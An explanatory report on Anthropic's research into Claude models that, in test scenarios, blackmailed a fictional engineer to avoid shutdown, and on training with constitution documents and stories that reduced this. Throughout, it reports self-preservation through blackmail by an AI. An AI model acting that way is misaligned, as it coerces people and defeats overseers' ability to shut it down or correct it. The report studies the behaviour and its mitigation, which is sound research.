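In tests, Anthropic's Claude models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of trials. According to Dataconomy, Anthropic wrote on X on 8 May 2026 that it believed the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". It added that its post-training at the time of the tests had not made the behaviour worse or better.

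*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) says that the model most likely learned what to expect of AI from science fiction, and does not blame AI safety writing. The paper argues that Claude's safety training had consisted mainly of conversations and did not prepare the model to act alone with tools, so Claude fell back on patterns from pretraining. As evidence, the paper reports that Claude misbehaved more often in one test when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

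The team then trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and on stories about AI systems that act well. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through further training.

These results show that new text can improve behaviour, but they are weaker evidence about where the bad behaviour came from. The team did not remove science fiction or any other text from pretraining to see whether the blackmail stopped, and good examples could help regardless of the original cause. Post-training on three million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas also cut the average rate of misbehaviour in three similar tests from 22% to about 1%.

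Anthropic's results appear to conflict with OpenAI's, but the experiments differed in important ways. OpenAI used stories about isolated choices, while Anthropic also described Claude's character and the reasons for its principles. Anthropic's further training rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct answers and included no safety training. The effect of Anthropic's documents may therefore have lasted because later training encouraged similar behaviour.

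Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, its shorter account of the work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail throughout this test. Anthropic changed several parts of its training during that period, so the perfect scores do not show how much the documents and stories contributed.
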